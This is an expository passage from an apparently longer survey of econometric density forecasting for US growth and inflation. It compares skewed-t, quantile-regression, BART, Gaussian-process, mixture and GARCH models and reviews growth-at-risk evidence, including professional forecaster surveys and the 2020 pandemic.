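Allowing a second peak barely changes the usual measures of risk. Mitchell and colleagues find that the expected shortfall and longrise of their densities follow those of the skewed-t very closely over the whole sample, and that the mean and variance are similar. Skewness and kurtosis differ, and the new densities are less negatively skewed in the 2007–09 crisis. A second peak replaces part of the skewed-t's long left tail.

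Neither version of the shape is firmly established. The code for *Vulnerable Growth* evaluates the skewed-t distribution only for growth between −15 and 10 percent. When Mitchell and colleagues removed these limits, the same quantiles gave far more extreme estimates of skewness and kurtosis.

In out-of-sample forecasts from 1993 to 2015, the second peaks were again less pronounced than in the full-sample estimates. The table compares the skewed-t with two versions of the flexible method, one using ordinary quantile regression and the other using Bayesian estimates that pull the coefficients towards zero to reduce the effect of chance.

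| | Ordinary, 1 quarter | Bayesian, 1 quarter | Ordinary, 1 year | Bayesian, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log score | −0.23 | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Change in CRPS | −1% | −2% | −1% | −2% |

None of the differences is statistically significant at conventional levels, and the log scores depend heavily on a few very bad forecasts during the financial crisis. One quarter ahead, the CRPS weighted towards the left tail is 0.39 for the skewed-t and 0.38 or 0.39 for the flexible method.

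A tie was likely even if the second peaks are real, because only about ten of the 92 quarters fell in recessions. In the earlier comparison of forecasts A and B, using a normal density when the true one had two clear peaks raised the expected CRPS by about 5 percent. An increase of that size in ten of the 92 quarters would raise the average by about half a percent. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the peaks exist, but they do show that ignoring the peaks would have made forecasts only slightly less accurate on average.

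Mitchell and colleagues instead argue that multiple peaks, which appear and disappear over the business cycle, should replace asymmetry as the main account of US growth risk. They reason that the new densities are at least as accurate as the skewed-t and can show these peaks, which the skewed-t cannot. But equal accuracy does not justify choosing the more complicated shape, so the case for it has to rest on the full-sample tests.

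### What better predictors do to the peaks

A density can have two peaks because the forecaster lacks information. Suppose that growth after a credit squeeze is near 2 percent if firms' orders are holding up and near −4 percent if they are falling. A forecaster who sees only the squeeze should issue a density with peaks at both values, but one who also sees the orders should issue a density with a single peak, at 2 or −4 percent.

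Mitchell and colleagues tested this idea by replacing the NFCI with two factors from work by Mikkel Plagborg-Møller and colleagues. One summarises overall economic conditions, and the other captures movements in financial variables unrelated to the first. The resulting densities were more symmetric during recessions, because more of their movement was a shift of the whole density, but some evidence of extra peaks remained.

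For forecasts one quarter ahead, the average CRPS improved from about 1.26 with the NFCI to 1.21 with the two factors. It improved further, to about 1.17, when Mitchell and colleagues dropped the financial factor and kept only past growth and the general factor. The log score also improved. For forecasts a year ahead, the financial factor improved the log score. At the short horizon, where second peaks are most prominent, information about the wider economy therefore improved the forecasts more than the financial information that produces the peaks.

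### Professional forecasters

Surveys offer evidence that doesn't depend on the NFCI. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed runs every quarter, economists assign probabilities to ranges of growth for the current calendar year and the next. The horizon therefore shrinks as the year goes on. To obtain a density for growth over a fixed four quarters, Ganics and colleagues combine the two:

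F(y) = w × F₀(y) + (1 − w) × F₁(y)

where F₀ is the cumulative distribution for the current year, averaged over respondents, and F₁ is the one for next year. They choose w to make the PITs of past combined forecasts as close to uniform as possible. It varies with the quarter of the year, and they re-estimate it over a moving window of 60 quarters.

The combined density from the survey for the second quarter of 2009 has two pronounced peaks for growth over the year to early 2010, and actual growth was very close to the upper peak. Both peaks appear whether Ganics and colleagues fit normal or skewed-t curves to the survey answers, and also when they fix the weights in advance instead of estimating them.

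Mitchell and colleagues cite this as evidence that professional forecasters' densities are sometimes multimodal. Ganics and colleagues are more careful, noting that the peaks come from their own procedure and that forecasters asked directly about the next four quarters might well have given a single-peaked density.

For example, suppose forecasters expect growth of −2.5 percent this year and 2 percent next year, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An equal mixture of the two densities has peaks near −2.5 and 2 because it treats the period being forecast as belonging entirely to one year or the other. But growth over a period that covers half of each year is roughly the average of the two rates, so these forecasters would put the most likely outcome near −0.25, at the bottom of the dip between the two peaks. The peaks show that forecasters expected a recession followed by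 a recovery, not that they were unsure whether a recession would occur.

Small changes in the procedure may also affect whether a forecast has two peaks. In a January 2020 draft, Ganics and colleagues reported that the most likely values for inflation in the early 2000s sometimes fell into two separate ranges, one around 2 percent and the other around 4 percent, but they found no such split in the 2021 version.

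In forecasts for 1998 to 2020, the combined densities passed calibration tests for GDP growth, while three single-peaked competitors each failed at least one. But the best CRPS for growth came from one of those competitors, a model by Clark, McCracken and Mertens that applies stochastic volatility to the survey's past forecast errors. That model also had the best Brier score for predicting growth of 1 percent or less, significantly better than the combinations with estimated weights. Ganics and colleagues describe second peaks as rare and short-lived, with little effect on average performance.

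A more direct check would use the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, which collects densities for fixed horizons as well as for calendar years. If the fixed-horizon densities had two peaks around turning points, the peaks could not come from mixing one year with the next. Researchers would have to examine each respondent's density separately, because averaging optimists with pessimists can also create two peaks.

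## Models that leave the shape of the density open

The kernel and quantile methods that found second peaks in forecasts of US growth use only a few predictors. Other models also leave the shape of the density open but can handle dozens of variables. Most of them start from the equation

y(t+1) = F(x(t)) + e(t+1)

where x(t) contains recent values of all the variables, F is the response function, which turns them into a forecast, and e(t+1) is the shock. In a linear VAR with normal errors, F is a straight line and e follows a bell curve. A more flexible model can let F bend, let the shocks follow any distribution, or do both.

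### How a bend in the response changes the density

If F is known and the shocks are normal, the density one quarter ahead is normal whatever the shape of F. Two quarters ahead, the uncertain values of the next quarter have passed through F, and any bend in F makes the density non-normal. A sharp threshold can produce two peaks, as in the invented economy described earlier, while a gentler bend produces skewness. Suppose growth next quarter is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and negative growth carries over in full to the following quarter but positive growth does not carry over at all. If the following quarter's shock is also normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, growth in that quarter has a mean of −1.2, a standard deviation of 3.5 and a skewness of −0.21.

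In practice nobody knows F. Bayesian estimation produces many plausible versions of it, and the predictive density is the average of the densities they imply (Martin, Frazier and colleagues, 2023, *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*). This averaging can make even the one-quarter-ahead density non-normal. If half the versions of F put growth after a credit squeeze at 2 percent and half put it at −3 percent, and the shocks have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the density has two peaks. They come from uncertainty about how the economy responds, so more data could leave only one.

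A flexible F can also fit a fat-tailed shock as if it were a nonlinear response, because most of these methods assume normal shocks. Clark, Huber and colleagues (2022) raise this problem in *Forecasting US Inflation Using Bayesian Nonparametric Models*. Under a normal density, a shock of six standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by 18 compared with a shock of zero. Under a Student's t density with 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance, the same shock lowers it by only 7.7. Bending F to pass close to an extreme quarter therefore raises the likelihood much more when the model assumes normal shocks. If output collapsed for reasons unrelated to prior conditions, the fitted F may predict another collapse whenever those conditions return.

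### Regression trees

A regression tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. One tree might ask whether the NFCI is above 1 and, if so, whether growth was negative last quarter. It could then add 0.02 points to the growth forecast if the answer to the first question is no, subtract 0.15 if both answers are yes, and subtract 0.05 otherwise. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) build F by adding up many such trees:

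F(x) = tree₁(x) + tree₂(x) + … + tree_S(x)

Each tree is a crude step function, but the sum of 200 can approximate a smooth curve or a sharp threshold. To prevent overfitting, the prior keeps each tree small and limits its contribution. Under the standard settings, 55 percent of trees have only one split. Accuracy changes little beyond about 50 trees.

The thresholds in the questions must lie within the range of past data, so F is flat beyond the most extreme values on record. Linear VARs extend the same straight line beyond that range, which is why some produced absurd forecasts after April 2020. A tree model avoids this, but it also can't predict that an unprecedented squeeze will do more damage than the worst one on record. According to conference slides from the European Central Bank (ECB, 2021), tree-based estimates of current-quarter growth adjusted quickly to the pandemic, and their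 densities were skewed, fat-tailed and multimodal.

*Tail Forecasting with Multivariate Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (Clark, Huber and colleagues, 2023) puts the trees in a VAR. In one version the trees model the whole response, and in another they model only what a linear VAR leaves unexplained. A third version combines a linear VAR with trees that split on recent forecast errors, so that a large error can change the next forecast.

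Using real-time US data, Clark and colleagues compared the tree models with a linear VAR with stochastic volatility, a VAR whose coefficients also drift, and a Bayesian quantile regression. The tree models improved both the overall density forecasts and the tail forecasts, especially at longer horizons. Better point forecasts contributed more to the overall gains than better shapes. This fits the earlier finding that a density with the right centre and width already describes most of the tail. However, the predictive densities responded in a highly nonlinear way when Clark and colleagues set the NFCI to different values.

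### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process replaces the steps with a smooth curve. It starts from the belief that similar conditions lead to similar outcomes, which it expresses as a covariance between the values of F at two sets of conditions, x and x′:

covariance = ξ × exp(−(φ/2) × distance²)

where the distance is between x and x′, ξ sets how far F can vary, and φ sets how quickly it can bend. With φ = 1, the correlation between the two values is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The forecast therefore relies mainly on past quarters that resemble the present, much as a kernel estimate does.

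In their inflation study, Clark and colleagues forecast US consumer prices from 1980 to the third quarter of 2021, using 29 predictors in their main version. Their benchmark, a model from James Stock and Mark Watson, is known to be hard to beat. It represents inflation as a slowly moving trend plus noise, with stochastic volatility. Compared with this benchmark, the Gaussian process reduced the mean squared error by about 6 percent one quarter ahead and about 14 percent a year ahead.

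For unusually low inflation, the quantile scores were 10 to 20 percent better than the benchmark's one quarter ahead and up to 40 percent better a year ahead. For unusually high inflation, they were worse by similar margins. The improvement for low inflation is relevant to recessions, when inflation regularly falls, but it did not appear in 1991–2000. The losses for high inflation mostly turned into gains in 2011–21, which ended with the sharp rise in prices after the pandemic.

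*A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (Chernis, Mumtaz and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to 105 quarterly US series. A few unobserved factors summarise the economy and follow a linear VAR, while a separate Gaussian process links them to each series. Because next quarter's factors are uncertain and GDP is a nonlinear function of them, the density for GDP can be skewed even one quarter ahead.

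The benchmark was a linear four-factor model with stochastic volatility, a type that many policy institutions use. The table shows how much the best Gaussian process version improved the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several variables at once. The variables were GDP, payroll employment, consumer prices and the Federal Reserve's policy rate.

| Forecasts for | One quarter ahead | Two years ahead |
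|---|---|---|
| 1992–2023 | 14% | 6% |
| 1992–2019 | 9% | 6% |
| 1992–2007 | 1% | 5% |

The short-horizon gains come almost entirely from the years after 2007, and partly from the policy rate, which was near zero for much of that time and could hardly fall further. For GDP growth, the best version improved the one-quarter-ahead CRPS by a statistically insignificant 7 percent over the full period. For payroll employment, there was no improvement at that horizon. Chernis and colleagues score whole densities rather than tails, and attribute much of the gain to densities more tightly concentrated around the outcome. Tighter densities are useful in ordinary quarters but provide little information about the risk of a slump.

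### Whether changing volatility still matters

In their tree study, Clark and colleagues found that changes in volatility matter less when the model allows a nonlinear response. When a linear model fails to predict a collapse, the estimated shock is huge and the variance has to rise to account for it. A nonlinear model may predict part of the collapse, so the shock is smaller and the variance needs to rise less. If this holds generally, some of what economists measure as changing volatility is actually a nonlinear response.

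For inflation, Clark and colleagues estimated each model with and without stochastic volatility. The table shows how much stochastic volatility added to the average log score.

| Predictors and horizon | Linear response | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Past inflation only, one quarter | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Past inflation only, one year | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 29 predictors, one quarter | −0.02 | 0.14 |
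| 29 predictors, one year | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Adding stochastic volatility improved the Gaussian process in all four rows, but in three of them it helped less than it did in the linear model, as the tree study would suggest. Chernis and colleagues also found that stochastic volatility improved their forecasts. In the calm sample that ends in 2007, it reduced the one-quarter-ahead energy score by 4 percent in a two-factor Gaussian process model and by 2 percent in a linear one. A nonlinear response can thus replace part of the movement in volatility, but forecasters have good reason to keep both.

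### Shocks of any shape

To free the distribution of the shocks, economists often use a Dirichlet process mixture, which has no fixed limit on the number of normal densities it combines:

density of e = w₁ N(μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂ N(μ₂, σ₂²) + …

A mixture with enough components can approximate a density of any shape. The prior gives the first component a random share of the total weight, the second a random share of what remains, and so on. A parameter α controls how quickly the remaining weight shrinks. With α at 0.5, the prior means of the first three weights are 67, 22 and 7 percent, so the model uses extra components only if the data support them.

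Clark and colleagues included this mixture in their inflation models partly to test whether the nonlinearity captured by the Gaussian process was really the effect of fat-tailed shocks. If it was, the Gaussian process's advantage over a linear response should shrink once both models allow irregular shocks. With 29 predictors and constant volatility, its advantage in log score was 0.09 with normal shocks and 0.08 with mixture shocks one quarter ahead, and 0.41 and 0.44 a year ahead. The nonlinearity therefore seems to be real, at least for inflation. The mixture added almost nothing to the Gaussian process once the model had stochastic volatility.

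In *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks*, Huber and Koop (2023) keep the response linear and make only the shocks flexible. Each shock is the sum of a draw from the mixture and a normal draw with stochastic volatility. This separates abrupt outliers from lasting changes in variance, much as the pandemic model of Carriero and colleagues does.

They forecast US data from 1977 to early 2022 with VARs of 4, 7 and 28 variables. The fairest benchmark is a VAR of the same size whose mixture has only one component, which makes the shocks normal. All the models include stochastic volatility. The table shows the percentage change in the quantile score from using many components instead of one, for the tail that matters in a recession. Negative numbers are improvements.

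| | 4 variables | 7 variables | 28 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 10 percent quantile, one quarter | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| GDP growth, 10 percent quantile, one year | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Unemployment, 90 percent quantile, one quarter | −7 | +15 | +5 |
| Unemployment, 90 percent quantile, one year | −8 | +19 | +11 |

Mixture shocks helped in the smallest model and mostly did harm in the others. Huber and Koop describe the tail results more favourably, saying they confirm, with some exceptions, that the mixture captures tails better. Their description differs partly because they also consider the opposite tails and models without stochastic volatility.

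The log score and the quantile score can lead to very different conclusions about a model. In the seven-variable model, the mixture raised the average log score for unemployment one quarter ahead by 1.24, a very large gain, but worsened the 90 percent quantile score by 15 percent. Huber and Koop find that the mixture's gains in joint log score come largely from the financial crisis and the pandemic. In such quarters, a density with a little probability far from its centre avoids an extremely poor log score, even if its 90 percent quantile is usually misplaced.

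The seven-variable model, fitted to the whole sample and this time with constant volatility outside the mixture, almost certainly needed four components. One covers most quarters. Another, with a much higher variance, covers the early 1970s, the years around 1980 and the financial crisis. The other two appear only in the pandemic, so the data provide little detail about the shape of ordinary recessions.

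A mixture can also miss fat tails when the VAR is large. Huber and Koop simulated 250 observations with shocks from a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The mixture used about four components on average in a VAR with 5 variables but only one in a VAR with 20, though the shocks were equally fat-tailed. Huber and Koop suggest that the extra predictors absorb some of the extreme outcomes, which is the same confusion between response and shock, now in a linear model. Another possible reason is that each extra component in a 20-variable model adds 20 means and 210 variances and covariances, so the data rarely justify one.

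### Letting recent data choose the component

In Huber and Koop's model, the weights of the components are the same every quarter, so the mixture alone gives no more warning of a slump than Student's t shocks do. Kalli and Griffin (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric vector autoregressive models*, make the weights depend on recent data. Their predictive density is

p(y | past) = ω₁(past) k₁(y | past) + ω₂(past) k₂(y | past) + …

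where each k is the density from a separate linear model with normal shocks. The weight ω of a component is proportional to its long-run weight times the density it gives to the recent past. Components that make recent data look typical therefore count for more.

Suppose there are two components, with long-run weights of 85 and 15 percent. Growth is normally distributed in both, with mean 3 and standard deviation 2.5 in the first, and mean −2 and standard deviation 3 in the second. The second component gets a weight of 4 percent after a quarter of 3 percent growth, and 52 percent after a quarter of −2 percent growth. The result resembles Hamilton's regimes, but the data determine how many components the model needs, and their weights depend directly on past observations.

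In this model, the mean responds nonlinearly to the past because the weights change, and the density one quarter ahead can have any number of peaks. Kalli and Griffin tested it on US and UK data against an ordinary Bayesian VAR and one with drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility, and found that it forecast better. They emphasise the short-run gains in the abstract and the gains at longer horizons in the introduction. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of the density's shape, since better forecasts of the mean or variance could also explain the gains.

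### Learning every quantile at once

IQ-BART, which O'Hagan and Ročková (2025), in *Generative Regression with IQ-BART*, introduced, does not separate the response from the shock. It uses trees to estimate the whole quantile function, Q(τ | x), in three steps:

1. Pair each past outcome with one or more random values of τ between 0 and 1.
2. Fit a sum of trees that can split on τ as well as on the predictors, using the quantile score at each τ to measure the fit.
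3. To forecast, draw many new values of τ and calculate Q(τ | x) for each. The results are draws from the predictive density.

Neighbouring quantiles share information, unlike in separate quantile regressions. A version of the prior that forces Q to rise with τ can also prevent the quantiles from crossing. Fitting all the quantiles this way amounts to choosing the density with the best CRPS on past data, subject to the prior. The CRPS is rather insensitive to a second peak, so misplacing one worsens the score only slightly.

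O'Hagan and Ročková forecast US growth one quarter ahead from current growth and the NFCI. They estimated the model on data through 2011 and tested it on the next 50 quarters. The interval score in the table adds the width of the 80 percent forecast interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Method | CRPS | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-BART | 2.95 | 38.5 |
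| Fixed family of densities with changing parameters | 2.99 | 42.6 |
| BART with normal shocks of constant variance | 3.03 | 40.8 |
| Linear autoregression | 3.06 | 38.8 |
| Gaussian process | 3.08 | 37.0 |
| Nonlinear autoregression | 4.04 | 73.3 |
| Quantile regression forest | 4.44 | 44.2 |
| Neural network for quantiles | 4.55 | 45.3 |

IQ-BART's CRPS is 4 percent better than that of the linear autoregression, and its interval score is 1 percent better. The test period contains only one recession, in 2020. The comparison also includes no model with stochastic volatility, which has been the hardest benchmark to beat for GDP.

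The neural network also learns Q from random values of τ, but its CRPS was 49 percent worse than that of the linear autoregression. A likely reason is that the training sample had only 157 quarters, while neural networks usually have many parameters. Chernis and colleagues note that neural networks and Gaussian processes are equivalent in some theoretical settings, yet the Gaussian process did about as well as the linear model here. The problem may therefore lie in how the network was fitted rather than in the kinds of curve it can represent. Pretrained forecasting models could ease the data shortage because they learn from large collections of other series. A fair test of such a model on past recessions would require that its training data not include them.

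O'Hagan and Ročková also used IQ-BART to forecast the NFCI itself. The densities for the next quarter had more than one peak in 2008, as in the kernel estimates by Adrian and colleagues. O'Hagan and Ročková measured how pronounced the peaks were by calculating how much smoothing it would take to leave only one. That amount rose as credit tightened and, to a lesser extent, as growth weakened.

This agreement adds little independent evidence, because O'Hagan and Ročková fitted the model to data from 1973 to 2024, which include the crisis and the quarters used for the kernel estimates. Also, the peaks are in financial conditions, and a forecast of growth would not necessarily have them.

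### The price of flexibility

Flexible models can overfit a short sample. Clark and colleagues found that their Gaussian process overfitted when ξ or φ was above 1, so they excluded such values. *Minnesota BART* (2025) proposes new priors for tree-based VARs, including a sparse one, and applies them to 22 US variables with 13 lags. Each equation has 286 possible predictors, but the first forecasts use only 160 quarters of data. In such a model the prior necessarily has a large influence on the predictive density, especially in the tails, where observations are fewest.

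Flexible models can avoid overfitting. When Huber and Koop simulated data with normal shocks, their mixture almost always reduced to a single component, and its coefficient estimates were practically as accurate as those of the normal model. Estimating an entire density is still harder than estimating one quantile. O'Hagan and Ročková's theoretical results imply that, with two predictors and a reasonably smooth quantile function, halving the error takes about 32 times as much data for the whole function and 16 times for a single quantile. In a test on 100 daily series from a forecasting competition, IQ-BART had the second-best median interval score of 13 methods but only the eleventh-best mean, so its occasional failures were severe.

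The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of variables. In a standard Bayesian VAR, according to Huber and Koop, the work needed to draw all the coefficients together grows with the sixth power of that number. Drawing them one equation at a time reduces this to the fourth power, so going from 7 to 28 variables multiplies the work by 256 instead of 4,096. Chernis and colleagues faced a similar problem with eight factors. If the factors can interact, even a coarse approximation to the curves needs 65,536 terms, whereas a finer one without interactions needs 64. The version without interactions forecast about as well, so interactions seem to matter little in these data.

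The results are also hard to interpret. A linear VAR has a coefficient for the effect of the NFCI on growth, but BART has hundreds of small trees, and very different sets of trees can produce the same F. To find out what the model implies about a credit squeeze, an economist has to change the NFCI, recompute the whole density and compare it with the original. The answer can depend on all the other variables, so a squeeze in a boom may need a separate calculation from a squeeze in a slump.

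## Whether the shape can be predicted in real time

Research on predictive densities often conflates the claims that the density is not normal, that its shape changes over time, and that a forecaster can predict the change. Each can be true without the next. Shocks with a constant Student's t distribution make the density non-normal but give it the same shape every quarter. A shape can also change in ways a forecaster can't predict. Suppose growth has a left-skewed distribution in half of all quarters and its mirror image, with the same mean, in the other half. If forecasters can't tell in advance which kind of quarter is coming, the correct forecast is an equal mixture of the two distributions, which is symmetric and never changes.

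Delle Monache and colleagues tested for constant asymmetry and rejected it, which is evidence that the density's shape changes over time. Their out-of-sample gains suggest that some of the change is predictable.

### What financial indicators add to other data

The most detailed case against predictability is *When Is Growth at Risk?* (Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues, 2020). It starts from the observation that financial and real indicators move together without a lag. By the time the NFCI jumps in a recession, output is usually already falling, so the index may mostly duplicate the information in other data.

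Plagborg-Møller and colleagues separate the two kinds of information by reducing a large set of monthly US series to two factors. These are a global factor, which captures what real, price, monetary and financial series have in common, and a financial factor, which captures what only the financial series share and is uncorrelated with the global one. Mitchell and colleagues later used the same two factors in place of the NFCI.

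They then applied the growth-at-risk procedure, which fits a skewed-t distribution to the quantiles predicted by quantile regressions. They used three sets of predictors, namely current growth alone, growth with the global factor, and growth with both the global and financial factors. The first estimates used data from 1975 to early 1984, and the forecasts run to 2019. One quarter ahead, both versions with factors predicted a sharp fall in the mean around the 2007–09 recession, and adding the financial factor did not visibly improve the forecasts. The variance rose only some quarters after the recession had begun. Skewness and kurtosis changed over time, but not in any pattern related to recessions. All three versions gave a low probability to the growth outcome in the first quarter of 2008.

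The scores support the same conclusion. One quarter ahead, the two versions with factors scored almost the same. Four quarters ahead, the financial factor improved the scores very slightly, but not throughout the sample.

Financial data could still help because they come out early. Share prices and interest rates are available one day after the month ends, compared with five days for employment, 16 for industrial production and 30 for consumer spending. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues tested this by forecasting current-quarter growth from 2005 to 2019, updating the factors on each release date using the data available at the time. Adding the financial factor barely changed the average error. A global factor that included financial series scored only slightly better than one without them, partly because surveys of purchasing managers also come out after one day.

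This test understates the timing advantage that market data have in practice. It uses only end-of-month prices and enters them on the first day of the next month, so a market collapse in the second week of a month doesn't enter the data until more than two weeks later.

### How precisely each moment can be estimated

The mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis are known as the first four moments of a density. To measure how well the data determine each one, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues fit a single model to US growth from 1975 to 2019. In the notation of the *Supplement* by Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020), slightly simplified, it is

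growth(t+1) = μ(t) + σ(t) × shock(t+1)

where the shock follows a skewed-t distribution with shape α(t) and a constant ν. The location μ, the logarithm of the scale σ, and α are each a constant plus coefficients times current growth and the two factors. That makes 13 parameters for 177 quarters. Bayesian estimation gives a range of plausible values for every moment at every date.

Only the mean is estimated precisely. The estimated standard deviation fluctuates, but it is most uncertain in the quarters when it swings most, and the paths of skewness and kurtosis are even less certain. The probability of negative growth next quarter varies a great deal and is estimated fairly precisely, but almost all of its movement comes from the mean. The probability that growth falls below its forecast mean, which would respond to a change in skewness, hardly moves. Expected shortfall falls in recessions,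 but its distance from the mean is nearly constant. A forecaster who wanted only a recession probability could therefore use a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes that amounts here to a normal density whose mean changes over time.

Higher moments, such as skewness, are hard to estimate from small samples. Suppose growth is normally distributed across 20 independent quarters of financial stress. The standard error of the mean is then about 22 percent of the standard deviation, and the standard error of the standard deviation is about 16 percent of its value. The standard error of skewness is about 0.5, so even a true skewness of −0.5 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

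US growth data since 1975 do not establish whether the skew is positive or negative on average. Two sets of parameters fit the data about equally well, one with a low mean and positive skewness, the other with a high mean and negative skewness. When Plagborg-Møller and colleagues drop the first five years and start the sample in 1980, the set with positive skewness no longer appears.

However, wide ranges do not show that a moment is constant. In the discussion published with the paper, Giovanni Ricco, one of its authors, pointed out that a flat line fits inside the range for the standard deviation. But uncertainty about the model's constant term moves the estimates for all dates up or down together. Suppose the plausible values run from 1.5 to 3 in calm quarters and from 2.5 to 5 in stressed ones. A flat line at 2.75 fits both ranges, even if every plausible set of parameters makes the stressed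 value two-thirds higher than the calm one.

The model also lets the standard deviation depend on current growth and the factors but not on its own past, so it tests whether these indicators predict volatility. The result is not evidence against stochastic volatility models, which infer volatility from the size of recent forecast errors.

### Thirteen economies

Data from other countries can add crises if the US data contain too few. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues assembled up to 34 predictors for each of 13 advanced economies from 1980 to 2018. These countries had 99 country-years of banking crisis between 1980 and 2016. The model's prior shrinks most coefficients close to zero but barely changes those on the most informative predictors, so predictors are selected as part of the estimation.

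The table shows the share of countries in which each predictor passed a lenient test. A predictor passes if the middle half of the plausible values for its coefficient excludes zero.

| Predictor | For the mean | For volatility |
|---|---|---|
| National share prices | 54% | 23% |
| House prices | 46% | 23% |
| Manufacturing production | 38% | 15% |
| Gap between long and short interest rates | 23% | 54% |
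| Expected volatility of US shares | 0% | 38% |
| Credit to companies | 8% | 0% |
| Credit to households | 0% | 0% |

No financial variable had a sizeable and reliable effect in more than a handful of countries, and some raised volatility in one country but lowered it in another. In the United States, the best predictor of volatility was the gap between top-rated corporate bond yields and Treasury yields. A one-standard-deviation change in that gap corresponded to a change in volatility of perhaps 10 to 30 percent, but an effect close to zero was also plausible. Lucrezia Reichlin, a co-author, said of the yield curve in Brookings' *When is growth at risk?* (2020) that "Sometimes it is, sometimes it isn't" a good predictor.

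The data set had no measure of corporate borrowing spreads outside the United States, so the comparison leaves out one of the most promising predictors. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues also estimated each country separately. This shows how much the countries differ, but each set of coefficients is still based on one country's few recessions.

No predictor of skewness mattered in more than a few countries. The density still looked asymmetric in most of the 11 countries where the estimation worked, leaning left in five, including the United States and Germany, and right in six, including the United Kingdom and Italy. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues measure asymmetry on a scale from 0 to 1 and find averages between 0.24 and 0.39, with little change over time. They accept that growth is non-normal but doubt that anyone can predict how the shape of its distribution will change.

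Even the evidence for asymmetry is weaker than those averages suggest. The scale does not distinguish left from right skew, so estimates that are skewed left in some cases and right in others still average well above zero. France scores 0.25 although its average shape parameter is −0.16, which is close to symmetric.

### The first months of 2020

Plagborg-Møller and colleagues used the pandemic, which began during their study, as a test. They computed densities for growth in the first and second quarters of 2020 from the data available on the first business days of February, March and April.

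Without financial data, the densities barely moved. With both factors, they shifted to the left in early April, when the March market figures entered the model and no economic indicators for the lockdown had yet appeared. But no version came close to predicting the fall in first-quarter output, which was 4.8 percent at an annual rate in the first official estimate.

Financial data helped here because no other data were available. The regime-switching model of Caldara and colleagues had already reacted by mid-March, which suggests that the end-of-month convention delayed the factor model's warning. Financial data added less in January 2009, when a forecaster estimating growth for the previous quarter already had economic data for October and November that showed output falling. The December market figures only confirmed the decline.

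### The discussants' replies

Mark Gertler, whose work on bank runs appears above, was one of two economists who commented on the study when it appeared. He was convinced that financial variables add little on their own, but noted that the global factor absorbs most of the interaction between finance and output because the two affect each other within the same quarter. A financial variable can therefore matter a great deal for the economy without improving the forecast.

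Gertler also objected to mixing credit quantities with credit prices. Lending typically starts to boom about three years before a crisis, while spreads widen only shortly before it. Neither is a reliable warning. In international data, a crisis followed two years of above-average credit growth 4.9 percent of the time, against 2.8 percent otherwise, so about 19 in 20 such warnings would be false. Central banks also respond to spreads, so a low spread after they promise to intervene is not the same signal as it was before. The spread on medium-grade US corporate bonds rose from 2 to nearly 4.25 percentage points in March 2020, then fell by about 1 point after the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds.

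Nellie Liang, a co-author of *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk*, argued that the way the factors were constructed biased the results against finding a role for finance. She ran her own quantile regressions for growth one quarter ahead, using an index of real activity that contains no financial series. After she removed everything the NFCI shared with this index, tighter financial conditions still lowered the 5 percent quantile significantly more than the median.

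Liang's result shows that the estimated role of finance depends heavily on which factor receives the movement that financial and real variables share. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues assign it to the global factor, while Liang assigns it to real activity alone, which leaves more for finance to explain. But her regressions are in-sample, and a quantile that falls further than the median can reflect a higher variance rather than a new shape. Her objection also doesn't affect the finding that out-of-sample skewness and kurtosis gave no usable signal, even with all the shared information included.

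Reichlin replied that she and two of her co-authors had earlier repeated the exercise with the data from *Vulnerable Growth* and reached similarly negative results out of sample. However, that earlier study, *Financial Variables as Predictors of Real Growth Vulnerability* by Reichlin, Ricco and Hasenzagl, found that the debt of households and non-financial companies gave a leading signal for the left tail, while credit spreads gave little advance information. This fits Gertler's point that quantities move earlier than prices.

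### A volatility model with a fixed shape

A direct test of whether a moving shape helps is to compare quantile regression with a model that rules it out. Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, did this for 24 OECD countries, using a GARCH model, which predicts the variance from recent squared errors. The usual version is

next variance = ω + a × (latest forecast error)² + b × (current variance)

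With the invented values ω = 1, a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, the variance averages 10. From that level, an error of 6 points raises the next variance to 15.2, while an error of zero lowers it to 8. If shocks are normal, the 5 percent quantile is then 6.4 points below the mean in the first case and 4.7 points below it in the second.

The shocks need not be normally distributed. In *Machine-learning Growth at Risk*, Adrian, Chen and colleagues (2025) follow Brownlees and Souza in estimating the distribution of the shocks from past errors, each divided by the standard deviation the model predicted for it. If these scaled errors are skewed or fat-tailed, so is the density one quarter ahead, but its skewness and kurtosis are the same every quarter.

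The quantile regressions used a set of proposed risk indicators, including the NFCI. Brownlees and Souza found that quantile regression and GARCH performed similarly and that, if anything, GARCH was more accurate. The evidence is closer to a tie than to the defeat for quantile regression that is often reported. A tie still counts against a predictable shape, because quantile regression used more information and was more flexible, yet forecast no better. At least part of the analysis also used a revised version of the NFCI, which gave quantile regression some information that was not available in real time. The result is compatible with a density whose non-normal shape is the same every quarter.

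### Financial conditions as they looked at the time

To avoid hindsight, Amburgey and McCracken used their reconstructed weekly versions of the NFCI to forecast quantiles of US growth from 1988 to 2019. They compared these forecasts with those from quantile regressions on past growth alone. The table shows the percentage change in the quantile score from adding the index, when the first forecast uses 60 quarters of data. Negative numbers are improvements.

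| Quantile | Real-time index, 1 quarter | Revised index, 1 quarter | Real-time index, 1 year | Revised index, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | −45.6 | −48.0 | −46.7 | −32.6 |
| 50 percent | +9.6 | +6.8 | +9.2 | +10.6 |
| 95 percent | +2.7 | +2.1 | +4.7 | +5.5 |

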